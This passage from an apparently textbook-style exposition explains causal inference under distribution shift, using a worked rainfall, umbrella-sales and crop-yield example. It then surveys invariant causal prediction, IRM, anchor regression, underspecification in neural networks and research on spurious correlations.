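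If all the variables are normally distributed and $v = 1$, at least three mechanisms produce exactly the same distribution of rainfall, sales and yield:

| Mechanism | Equations | Effect of one unit of sales on yield |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers spend the harvest on umbrellas | $y = x_1 + n_1$, $\;x_2 = y + n_2$ | 0 |
| Unrecorded wealth $h$ raises both | $y = x_1 + h$, $\;x_2 = x_1 + h + n_2$ | 0 |
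| Umbrellas help the crops | $x_2 = x_1 + m_1$, $\;y = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + m_2$ | 0.5 |

The wealth term $h$ has variance 1, and the noise terms $m_1$ and $m_2$ have variances 2 and 0.5. Every regression on these data gives the same result under all three mechanisms. A researcher might have no reason to reject the third mechanism if the variables were two unfamiliar blood markers instead of rainfall and umbrellas.

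### Setting rainfall and sales separately

An experiment can distinguish the third mechanism from the other two. Suppose the agronomist tosses one coin for each district to decide whether to irrigate it, and another to decide whether to give away umbrellas there. Water and umbrella numbers then cannot depend on the harvest, on wealth or on each other, so their least-squares weights equal their causal effects. In the original example, where $y = 2c$, the average yield would be −2 with low water and 2 with high water, whether there were few umbrellas or many.

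Rainfall and umbrella use have to vary separately. Randomising only the umbrellas reveals their effect, but the weight on natural rainfall may still include the effect of altitude or some other hidden cause. If clouds are seeded and shoppers respond to the rain, the two predictors still vary almost together, which is why that design needed so many records in the earlier calculation. The results apply to ordinary farming only if irrigation affects crops as rain does.

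Such experiments are often too expensive or impossible. Researchers can instead look for places and periods in which the predictors changed for other reasons.

### Comparing environments

Suppose a second district has noisier umbrella sales, with $v = 4$. Least squares there gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, so at least one of the weights is not a fixed effect on yield. A regression on rainfall alone gives a slope of 1 and an error variance of 1 in both districts.

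Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a method called invariant causal prediction. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty one, the method tests whether a single regression holds in all environments, with the same weights and error distribution. It reports only the predictors common to all the subsets that pass.

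The proof of the guarantee assumes that no environment interferes with the outcome directly and that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. The regression on the true causes is then the same in every environment. If each test wrongly rejects a correct subset at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, the method can report only members of that set, so it reports a false cause at most 5% of the time. However, the method may report no causes at all.

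Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the environments differently. It transforms the predictors into a representation, then predicts the outcome from that. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines such a model as invariant if the same final step is best in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes IRM as choosing the invariant model with the lowest total training error.

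In the example, let the representation be the single number $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The final step can only rescale $f$, so $f$ is invariant if no rescaling would lower the error in either district. This requires

$$\operatorname{avg}(f\,y) = \operatorname{avg}(f^2)$$

in both. The left side is $w_1 + 2w_2$ whatever the value of $v$, while the right side is $w_1^2 + 2w_1w_2 + (2+v)\,w_2^2$. The two can agree at both $v = 1$ and $v = 4$ only if $w_2 = 0$, which leaves $w_1 = w_1^2$ and hence a rainfall weight of 0 or 1. IRM chooses 1 because it has the lower error.

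The two methods can give different answers, depending on what changes between the districts. In the table, the second district has $v = 4$, rainfall with variance 4, or both.

| | Only sales noise changes | Only rainfall changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors | passes | fails | fails |
| Rainfall | passes | passes | passes |
| Sales | fails | fails | fails |
| Rainfall and sales | fails | passes | fails |
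| Causes that invariant causal prediction reports | none | rainfall | rainfall |
| IRM weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |

If only the sales noise changes, yields have the same distribution in both districts, so the empty subset passes and invariant causal prediction identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues point out that interventions on effects of the outcome only rule those variables out as causes. IRM finds the right weights in this case. If only rainfall changes, the link from harvest to sales is the same in both districts, and the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ are optimal in each. IRM selects these weights because they have lower error, so it relies on sales just as ordinary least squares does. Invariant causal prediction avoids this mistake because it reports only the variables common to all passing subsets.

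Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, their method finds every cause of the outcome if each predictor has an environment in which it alone is disturbed. A disturbance can be setting the predictor to a fixed value other than its old average or changing the variance of its noise. For some causal structures, a single intervention on the right predictor is enough.

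One can split a single dataset into environments by a variable that the outcome does not affect, such as the decade or the district, and the guarantee still holds. Splitting the seasons by yield would invalidate the guarantee, because selecting on yield would change the relation between yield and its causes.

### Where invariance is not enough

If $s = c$ in every district, as in the original example, rainfall alone and sales alone both pass the invariance test, so neither method gives a reason to prefer rainfall. If sales differ from rainfall in some district and there is no hidden cause, ordinary least squares on the combined records already finds the right weights. Comparing environments is most useful when an effect of the outcome or a hidden cause biases the fit.

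Nearly invariant predictors can also fail. Implementations of IRM often replace its strict condition with a penalty for departing from it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear classifier that matches the best invariant classifier on almost all the training data and the ordinary, non-invariant one on all other inputs. Its penalty is close to zero because it departs from the invariant classifier on so few training inputs. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it matches the non-invariant classifier on nearly all inputs, so it performs like a classifier trained without regard to invariance.

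A hidden common cause creates a different problem. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example that also works for two farming regions, one dry and one wet. Let $a$ be −1 in the first and 1 in the second, and let $h$ be altitude, which no one recorded:

$$x = a + h + \text{noise}, \qquad y = x + 2h + \text{noise}.$$

Here $x$ is rainfall, its effect on yield is 1, and altitude and both noise terms have variance 1. The fitted slope within each region is 2, because wetter places are also higher, and altitude also raises yield. The two fitted lines have different intercepts, so the regression on rainfall fails the invariance test even though rainfall is a cause of yield.

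Comparing the regions' averages gives the correct slope. Average rainfall and average yield both rise by 2 from the dry region to the wet one, so the slope is 1. Altitude does not bias this comparison because its average is the same in both regions. Economists call a variable like $a$ an instrument. It must affect yield only through rainfall and be unrelated to the hidden cause.

### Anchor regression

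Least squares on the combined data gives rainfall a weight of 5/3. Whether the causal weight of 1 predicts better depends on how far rainfall shifts. Suppose that in a new region rainfall is $x = t + h + \text{noise}$, where $t$ takes the place of $a$. With a weight $b$ on rainfall, the average squared error is

$$(1-b)^2\,t^2 + (3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 .$$

The causal weight removes the term with $t$, but it also gives up the information about altitude that rainfall contains. Anchor regression is a compromise between the two. It splits each miss into the average miss in its region and the remainder, and minimises

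$$\operatorname{avg}\big[(\text{remainder})^2\big] + \gamma\,\operatorname{avg}\big[(\text{regional average miss})^2\big].$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. At $\gamma = 0$ only the variation within regions counts, and as γ grows the result approaches the slope between regions. In the example the weight is $(\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$, which is 1.29 for $\gamma = 5$. The formula above then gives these errors:

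| Method | Weight on rainfall | $t = 0$ | $t = 1.8$ | $t = 3$ | $t = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within regions, γ = 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| Least squares, γ = 1 | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Causal effect, γ → ∞ | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal weight predicts worse than least squares until the shift exceeds 2, and worse than anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ until the shift exceeds about 3.5. An agronomist who expects only moderate changes in rainfall would forecast better without using the causal effect.

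Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor objective equals the largest average squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts act in the same directions as the differences between the training environments, and γ limits their squared size (in the example, $t^2 \le \gamma$). The theorem doesn't require $a$ to be a valid instrument. If the environment also affects yield or the hidden cause directly, the causal effect is no longer identifiable, but the guarantee for predictions still holds.

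The guarantee covers only directions in which the environments' averages differed. Rainfall, sales and yield had the same averages in both districts in the example of sales after the harvest, where only the noise in sales changed. The regional average miss is then zero for every choice of weights, so with equal numbers of records from $v = 1$ and $v = 4$, anchor regression returns the pooled least-squares weights $(0.71, 0.29)$ for any positive γ. A later method, distributionally robust invariant gradients (DRIG), also uses changes in variance.

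### Effects are identifiable only along directions that shifted

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can predict when the new data shift in directions that never shifted in training. They assume that

$$x = A + \eta, \qquad y = \beta\cdot x + \xi ,$$

where $A$ is a shift whose distribution differs between environments. The terms η and ξ may be correlated, which allows for hidden causes, but their joint distribution is the same everywhere. One training environment has no shift and serves as the reference.

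Two averages show which effects the data determine. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of η, $q$ the list of covariances between η and ξ, and $D$ the average of $AA'$ in a shifted environment. Then

$$\operatorname{avg}(x\,y) = \Sigma\beta + q \quad\text{in the reference, and}\quad (\Sigma + D)\,\beta + q \quad\text{in the shifted environment.}$$

Subtracting the first from the second cancels the unknown $q$ and leaves $D\beta$. The predictors' own averages determine $D$, so this difference gives the effects along every direction in which $D$ is not zero. The data do not constrain the effects in other directions.

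In the example with sales after the harvest, raising $v$ from 1 to 4 adds variance 3 to sales and nothing to rainfall. The averages of $x_1y$ and $x_2y$ are 1 and 2 in both districts, so $D\beta = 0$ and therefore $3\beta_2 = 0$. Sales have no effect on yield. The effect of rainfall remains open, because once we allow for hidden causes, the model

$$y = (1+a)\,x_1 + (n_1 - a\,x_1)$$

fits the data equally well for every number $a$. At $a = -3$, each unit of rain removes two units of yield, and wet places make up for it with much better soil. The set of equivalent models contains one for each $a$, and more records from the same two districts would not shrink it. Invariant causal prediction excludes such models by assuming that there are no hidden causes.

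If $D$ is invertible, all of β is identifiable. One shifted environment can be enough if every predictor gains independent variation in it, and Peters and colleagues also prove this case. A shift in averages alone identifies β along only one direction per environment.

### The worst case over all equivalent models

Kostin and colleagues judge a set of weights $w$ by its largest average squared error over all equivalent models and all permitted test shifts. Without a limit on the unidentified effects this error could be infinite, so they assume that the list of true effects has a length of at most $C$. Their Theorem 3.1 then gives the worst-case error as

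$$\kappa\,\big(B + \lVert w_U\rVert\big)^2 + \gamma\,(w-\beta_S)'M\,(w-\beta_S) + \operatorname{avg}_0\big[(y - w\cdot x)^2\big].$$

The last term is the error in the reference environment. The middle term covers test shifts in directions that also shifted in training. In that term, $\beta_S$ is the identified part of the effects, $M$ describes the shifts, and γ sets their strength. The first term covers test shifts in new directions. There, κ limits the squared size of the new shifts, $w_U$ is the part of $w$ along those directions, and $B = \sqrt{C^2 - \lVert\beta_S\rVert^2}$ is the largest possible length of the unidentified effects.

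To explain the first term, suppose the model gives a new direction the weight $b$ and the true effect is $e$. A shift of size $\sqrt\kappa$ then adds an error of $\kappa(e-b)^2$. In the worst case, $e$ has magnitude $B$ and the opposite sign to $b$, which makes the error $\kappa(B + |b|)^2$. This worst-case error is smallest at $b = 0$, since any other weight might have the wrong sign.

A nonzero weight may still improve predictions in the reference environment, so the best choice depends on κ. For the two districts, suppose that sales may shift arbitrarily far, which forces their weight to zero, and that $C = 2$. The worst-case error for a rainfall weight $b$ is

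$$\kappa\,(2 + |b|)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 .$$

The best $b$ is 1 at κ = 0, 0.4 at κ = 0.25, and exactly 0 from κ = 0.5 upwards. Near $b = 0$, a small increase in $b$ lowers the reference error at a rate of 2 and raises the first term at a rate of $4\kappa$, so from κ = 0.5 upwards the decrease no longer exceeds the increase. Kostin and colleagues prove the general result that when new shifts are large enough, the best worst-case predictor ignores the directions of those shifts entirely.

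This resembles the earlier argument for the minimum-norm solution, which also guards against effects of unknown sign, but here the protection reduces accuracy on the training distribution. It can also be excessive. At κ = 1, ignoring rainfall has a worst-case error of 6, compared with 10 for the causal weight of 1. But rainfall's true effect here is 1, so under the largest permitted rainfall shift, the actual error is 3 for the model that ignores rainfall and 1 for the causal weight. An agronomist who can rule out a hidden cause should use that knowledge. The bound $C$ also has to come from outside the data, and a larger $C$ makes the method drop a direction sooner.

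Anchor regression and least squares do not include the first term, so they may keep a substantial weight on a direction that has never shifted. Kostin and colleagues simulated 15 predictors in seven environments, with shifts in six directions. As test shifts within those six directions grew, the error of anchor regression levelled off, while that of least squares kept rising. When the test shifts also included two new directions, the errors of both rose much faster than that of the worst-case method.

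### The gene-expression experiment

Kostin and colleagues also tested the methods on gene activity measured in single human cells, some undisturbed and others in which biologists had suppressed one gene. The researchers chose 28 genes that are always active in undisturbed cells and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined 10,691 undisturbed cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. Three choices of suppressed gene for each of the 28 predicted genes gave 84 training sets.

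In the test set, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from interventions on the other two predictor genes, and the rest came from the same intervention as in training. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift by including only the cells closest to the undisturbed average or adding more distant ones.

Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test data contained no unseen interventions. When the data contained some, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the worst-case method did best. Its lead grew with the share of unseen interventions. As the shifts became stronger, its error stayed fairly stable, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably.

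A benchmark whose test shifts resemble its training shifts would therefore have favoured a different method. The result is encouraging because gene activity may not follow the linear model that the theorem assumes. But Kostin and colleagues set the bound on unidentified effects to 1 and γ to 50, and someone with a new problem would have to choose these values without seeing the test shifts.

### How many environments are enough

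When several spurious predictors are effects of the outcome, two environments may be too few to rule them out. Suppose two such predictors, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each equal the yield $y$ plus noise in the first district, and equal $2y$ and $3y$ plus the same kinds of noise in the second. Each predictor's relation to the yield changes, but the combination $2x_2 - x_3$ equals $y$ plus noise in both districts. Comparing the two districts therefore cannot expose a model that uses this combination, and the model may fail in a third.

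Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, give a condition that excludes such combinations. They study linear models with normal noise in which environment $e$ links the spurious predictors to the outcome through a list of strengths $\mu_e$, here $(1,1)$ and $(2,3)$. They form the matrix

$$F = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})' .$$

The rank of $F$ is the number of independent directions in which the strengths differ. If this rank equals the number of spurious dimensions, comparing environments identifies the invariant part of the predictors, except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. Since $m$ environments give a rank of at most $m - 1$, there must be at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, such as eleven environments for ten dimensions.

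The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments can be enough if the spurious links have a simpler structure. Eleven environments are not always enough, because several may differ in the same direction. If the strengths are the same in every environment, no number of records identifies the invariant part. In a special case of the model, Zhou and colleagues find that the number of records needed grows as the inverse square of the difference between environments, so half the difference requires four times as many records.

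They also trained neural networks on digits whose colour correlated with the label. IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group was 61% when the training environments did not differ and 84% when they differed strongly. Ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so most of the gain came from the data rather than from IRM. IRM was already seven points ahead when the environments did not differ, and comparing environments cannot explain that lead.

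Even an identifiable answer may take too long to compute. Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the predictors, or about a million subsets for 20 predictors. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of records. If a certain related problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm can solve them with that many records.

### Fitting every training record can prevent invariance

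A method can also miss the invariant solution because it insists on fitting the training data perfectly. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove this for linear classifiers, which predict a label $y$ of −1 or 1 from the sign of $w\cdot x$. In their model, environment $e$ produces

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta_e\,\mu_s + \text{noise},$$

where the causal signal $\mu_c$ has the same strength everywhere and the strength $\theta_e$ of the spurious signal $\mu_s$ varies. The two signals are perpendicular. There are two training environments and far more predictors than records.

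Wald and colleagues show that for suitable signal strengths and enough predictors, any method that classifies every training record correctly by some minimum margin will very probably rely on the spurious signal. The resulting classifier is wrong at least half the time in some environment with θ between −1 and 1. A classifier that uses only $\mu_c$ would also fit every record, but with so many predictors no method can reliably tell it from the other perfect fits.

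With so many predictors, the useful part of $w$ is essentially a weighted sum of the training records, each multiplied by its label. Every record in the first environment, where θ = 1, contributes some of the spurious signal. If θ = 0 in the second environment, its records contribute none, so $w$ is free of the spurious signal only if the first environment's contributions cancel each other. But fitting all of the first environment's records with a margin requires their weights to have a positive total, so some of the spurious signal remains.

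In the same setting, a method that does not require a perfect fit can succeed. Wald and colleagues use half the data to train one classifier per environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$. They use the other half to choose two weights for combining these classifiers, requiring that records with label 1 receive the same average score in both environments. For example, if θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, then $w_2 - 0.5\,w_1$ cancels the spurious signal and keeps half of the causal one. Because two weights are too few to fit every record, the comparison between environments can determine them.

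## The same ambiguity in neural networks

A linear model can only weight the columns it receives, whereas a neural network builds new predictors from them. Its units work like those of the random-features model described earlier, except that training also adjusts the weights inside them, and later units can combine the results of earlier ones. One common activation, written $[x]_+$, returns $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With two such units, a network can predict the harvest from rainfall as

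$$2c = 2\,[c]_+ - 2\,[-c]_+ .$$

This prediction stays the same for every possible season if we double the weight into a unit and halve the weight out of it, or if we swap the two units. A network's individual weights are therefore not identifiable even from perfect data, but this is harmless, as it is when a regression includes floor area in both square feet and square metres. Ambiguity matters when networks make the same predictions on the training data but different ones elsewhere.

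This ambiguity is wider than in linear regression. When $s = c$, two linear models that fit the records can differ only by a multiple of $s - c$, so one dry season with an umbrella promotion settled both weights. A network could instead compute

$$f(c,s) = 2c - 2\,[c-s]_+ .$$

This equals $2c$ in every ordinary season, and it correctly gives −2 for the dry season with a promotion, $(-1, 1)$. For a wet season with poor sales, $(1,-1)$, it also gives −2, but the yield is 2. Unless the shape of the function is restricted in some way, a record that breaks the correlation is informative only about similar records.

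The error surface also changes, because a weighted average of two solutions may no longer be a solution, as it always was in least squares. Suppose two networks both compute the formula for $2c$ above, but with their units in opposite order. Averaging their weights gives a network whose weights are all zero, which predicts an average harvest every year.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its usual name in this field. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that predict equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with structural failure, in which the best model for the training distribution must use a spurious predictor, as when umbrella sales follow the harvest. Identically trained models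 should share the same defects under structural failure, but they can behave differently on new data when the training procedure is underspecified.

D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days and a transmission rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. Yet the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5%. The equally good solutions lie on the curve $\beta = 0.2 + 1/D$ instead of a straight line. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast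 depended on the starting value of $D$.

Another example is a linear regression on real genetic data. Many genetic variants are nearly collinear, so analysts often sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from different selections of variants. The models were about equally accurate for held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.135, so choosing the model that was most accurate on British data would have done little to improve accuracy for non-British participants.

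In their best-known experiments, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classification network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With 50,000 test images, sampling noise would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. The copies had therefore learned different functions, and their scores on ordinary images did not predict which would classify pixelated images best.

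Pairs of copies of the model gave different labels to 16% of ordinary test images and to 51% of images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Part of this increase occurs because ObjectNet is harder. Average accuracy on it was 26%, and two models that both mislabel an image can choose different wrong labels.

The same thing happened when the output was a number. D'Amour and colleagues trained each of five pretrained language models 20 times to score how similar two sentences are, which produced 100 models. Every model's scores had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then compared sentences about "a doctor" or another profession with the same sentences about "a man" or "a woman" to measure each model's gender associations. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged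 from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

### Training models to disagree

Changing the random seed explores only the solutions that the usual training method tends to find. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, search for other solutions by training several networks at once and penalising them for relying on the same features. Their method compares the networks' input gradients, which list how fast a prediction changes as each input changes. For a linear model, the input gradient is just the list of weights. For each pair of networks with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, they add the penalty

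$$\frac{(g_1 \cdot g_2)^2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2\,\lVert g_2\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular and 1 when they point along the same line. The networks must still fit the training labels.

The models $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ fit the umbrella records perfectly and incur no penalty. But $(3,-1)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$ do equally well, because $3 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1.5 = 0$. So the method can reveal the ambiguity without identifying the causal model.

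Images need a further condition because a photograph has so many pixels that networks can give the same answer on every realistic image and still have perpendicular gradients, by each reacting to a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural data. They learn which changes do occur from unlabelled examples, ideally including the kind expected in use. If the unlabelled seasons also had $s = c$, the method would treat only joint rises and falls in rainfall and sales as natural, and would push both models towards $(1,1)$. It therefore needs inputs that break the correlation, but not their outcomes.

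Tests of the method used images made of four tiles, each from a different dataset and each showing one of two classes. In training, all four tiles matched the label perfectly, much like four identical columns in a regression. In each of four test sets, only one tile still matched. A model trained the ordinary way relied only on the tile with a handwritten 0 or 1. Its accuracy was 99.8% on the test set where that tile matched the label and about 50%, or chance, on the other three.

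The researchers trained eight networks with both penalties, then trained each network further on its own features. The best network for each tile scored between 67% and nearly 100%, close to the scores of networks trained directly on the test conditions. However, the researchers used the test labels to pick the best network for each tile. They could not have picked it by accuracy on images like those in the training set, because all four tiles predicted the training labels equally well.

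They also applied the method to Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals that a model must classify as tumour or normal. They kept an existing network's features fixed and retrained only the final linear classifier. With ordinary training, accuracy on images from new hospitals was 68.4% and hardly varied with the random seed. After further training and combination, the best of 12 classifiers trained to differ from one another reached 82.5%.

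This choice again relied on labels from the new hospitals. Teney and colleagues found that using only 1% of those labels, fewer than 1,000 images, gave almost exactly the same ranking of the models as using the full set. A small labelled sample from where the model will be used may therefore be enough to choose among candidates, provided that training has produced a good one.

### Disagreement and agreement

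If two models predict different yields for the same season, at least one must be wrong. Write $f_1$ and $f_2$ for their predictions. For any outcome $y$,

$$(f_1 - f_2)^2 \le 2\,(f_1 - y)^2 + 2\,(f_2 - y)^2 .$$

On the new data, at least one model's mean squared error is therefore at least a quarter of the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. For the season $(1,-1)$, the models $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ predict 2 and −2. The squared difference is 16, so at least one model must have a squared error of at least 4. An agronomist can calculate this bound before the harvest, but it does not identify the worse model. A large difference can also come from ordinary noise in the fits, with no spurious predictor involved.

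Agreement gives no corresponding upper limit on the error, because the models may all be wrong in the same way. When $s = c$, gradient descent from zero always ends at $(1,1)$, so fifty runs would agree on every future season, including those they all got wrong. With the real classifiers for tissue images, different seeds gave almost the same accuracy, yet much better classifiers of the same form existed. D'Amour and colleagues likewise treat variation between seeds as a conservative indicator of underspecification.

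Averaging the models' predictions does not solve the problem. The average of the models $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ is the model $(1,1)$, which still predicts incorrectly during a promotion. Simple averaging also failed on the four-tile images.

### When better accuracy on familiar data means worse accuracy elsewhere

So far, the reliable model has matched the others on familiar data. Several large studies of image and language models even found that accuracy on familiar and on shifted data usually rose together. A 2023 study by Teney, Lin and colleagues, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found exceptions. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

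They used Camelyon17 again, with ten networks pretrained from different seeds. They retrained each network's final classifier with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained 24,000 more varied models by penalizing similar input gradients. Within most of the pretrained networks, the models that were more accurate on familiar hospitals were less accurate on new ones. Among the more varied models, the two accuracies at first rose together and then moved in opposite directions.

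Teney and colleagues (2023) suggest that earlier work missed this because it sampled too narrow a range of models. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern disappeared. The models instead formed a vertical line, with similar accuracy on familiar hospitals and very different accuracy on new ones. Researchers who keep only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy can't find out whether any of the discarded models do better on new data.

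The researchers found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, an artificial set of bird photographs in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. In another, models sorted research abstracts by subject and were tested on abstracts from a different period. All these are classification tasks. The researchers say they cannot estimate how common such trade-offs are, and the pattern was clearer for some pretrained networks than for others.

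The earlier example of umbrella sales after the harvest has the same trade-off. Teney and colleagues call such a trade-off "misspecification", even when the model can represent the true relation. It arises when the spurious feature adds information about the outcome in the training data. If the spurious feature only duplicates the causal one, as when $s = c$, a model can ignore it without losing training accuracy.

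### Regression with deep networks

Most research on spurious features in neural networks concerns classification. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares classification with regression, using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. When each colour usually appeared with certain digits, a classifier tended to get the unusual pairings either completely right or completely wrong. In the regression task, the network estimated the angle of a rotated digit, and each colour usually appeared with a certain range of angles. Its error grew gradually as the angle moved away from the colour's usual range.

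Xu and colleagues then tested regression on four real tasks. Networks estimated age from photographs of faces, temperature from webcam images, a poverty index from satellite images, and the run time of computer programs from their code. The researchers treated race, the camera, the country and the programming language, respectively, as the spurious attributes. They divided each target into intervals and counted the training records for each combination of interval and attribute. The table groups the combinations by that count and gives the average absolute error of ordinary training for each group.

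| Task | More than 100 records | 20 to 100 | Fewer than 20 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 4.34 | 6.24 | 7.19 | 9.83 |
| Temperature | 2.27 | 2.94 | 4.49 | 5.22 |
| Poverty index | 0.256 | 0.335 | 0.494 | 0.744 |
| Code run time (milliseconds) | 165.4 | 268.8 | 529.8 | no such group |

Errors rise steadily as combinations get rarer, which is consistent with the model relying on the attribute but does not prove it. Rare combinations may also contain more extreme ages or temperatures, which could be harder to predict regardless of the attribute. "Spurious" is also a doubtful description of the correlation for programs, because a program's language affects how fast it runs.

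To reduce these errors, Xu and colleagues give rare combinations more influence in training. Simple counts would be erratic, so they smooth them in two ways. A record gets some credit for records with the same attribute and a nearby target, and for records whose attribute has a similar distribution of targets. Its influence then falls as the smoothed count rises. A second version of the method judges the similarity of attributes by the features that the network has learned. These are the results for the first version:

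| Task | Overall error, ordinary training | Overall error, reweighted | Unseen combinations, ordinary | Unseen combinations, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 7.39 | 7.30 | 9.83 | 9.79 |
| Temperature | 3.68 | 3.54 | 5.22 | 4.78 |
| Poverty index | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.744 | 0.720 |
| Code run time | 268.7 | 243.4 | – | – |

The largest overall gain was about 9%, for code. A much simpler rule, which weights each record by one over the square root of an ordinary count, already lowered that error to 248.2. For temperature, the simple rule did as well as the new method. Reweighting also made predictions slightly worse for the most common combinations in three of the four tasks.

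Even the improved error for code is large. Run times in the dataset lie between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds, and Xu and colleagues aim to predict them on test data spread evenly over that range. On perfectly even data, always guessing 500 milliseconds would give an average error of 250.

Results for combinations with no training records improved by 0.4% for age, 3% for the poverty index and 8% for temperature. Since these combinations have no records to reweight, the gains must come from what the network learns from other combinations. The averages also hide severe failures. For the worst unseen combination of age and race, the average error was 74 years with ordinary training and 76 with reweighting. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues removed whole age ranges from the training photographs, and their method did better on the missing ages than ordinary training did.

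### The size of the training steps

Some training choices change how much a network relies on spurious features, even when every version fits the training data perfectly. One is the learning rate, which is the step size in gradient descent. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied its effect on image classification. In one experiment, a network had to recognise coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in all but 2.5% of the training images.

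The researchers trained a ResNet18 network at different learning rates until it classified every training image correctly. On test images where colour gave no clue to the digit, accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% and was generally higher with larger learning rates. The size of the effect depended on the network and the task. On another dataset, whose images each paired an object with a digit, a simpler network's accuracy varied only between 35.2% and 35.4%.

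Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the exceptions to the colour pattern. Early in training, the network relies mostly on colour, so it gets the exceptions wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, which makes both its correct and incorrect answers more confident. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss that is close to zero for confident correct answers and keeps growing as wrong answers become more confident. The exceptions therefore dominate the next steps and push the network away from colour.

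Suppose, for example, that a two-class network favours the class suggested by colour by a margin of $k$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-k})$ for an ordinary image and $\log(1+e^{k})$ for an exception. If 2.5% of images are exceptions, they contribute about 10% of the total loss at $k = 1$ and 95% at $k = 5$. In effect, large steps reweight the data towards the exceptions without requiring labels for them.

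It is unclear whether this explanation carries over to regression. With squared error, inflated predictions are wrong for ordinary records as well as exceptions, so growth in the outputs does not single out the exceptions. In linear regression, the step size does not affect which solution gradient descent reaches. The explanation also requires exceptions in the training data, and there are none when $s = c$ in every row.

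The evidence for the mechanism is partly correlational. Networks in which the exceptions had dominated the loss most strongly at some point in training were also the most accurate on the unbiased test. Other settings besides the learning rate have a similar effect. In a comparison on the coloured digits, tuning the learning rate gave a best accuracy of 92.2%, while tuning the batch size, the momentum or a penalty on the weights gave about 90% or 91%.

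### Labels from a weaker model

A network can also learn spurious associations from its labels. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels new data and a stronger pretrained model learns from those labels. The stronger model often becomes more accurate than the weaker one. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines whether the stronger model still does better when both models learn from biased data.

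Their theory concerns minimum-norm least squares on fixed features. A minority group contains the records that break the usual association, such as water birds photographed on land. It makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the teacher's labelled data and $\eta_u$ of the data that the teacher labels for the student. Suppose the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, unlabelled data are plentiful, and half the test records belong to the minority. The excess errors are then proportional to

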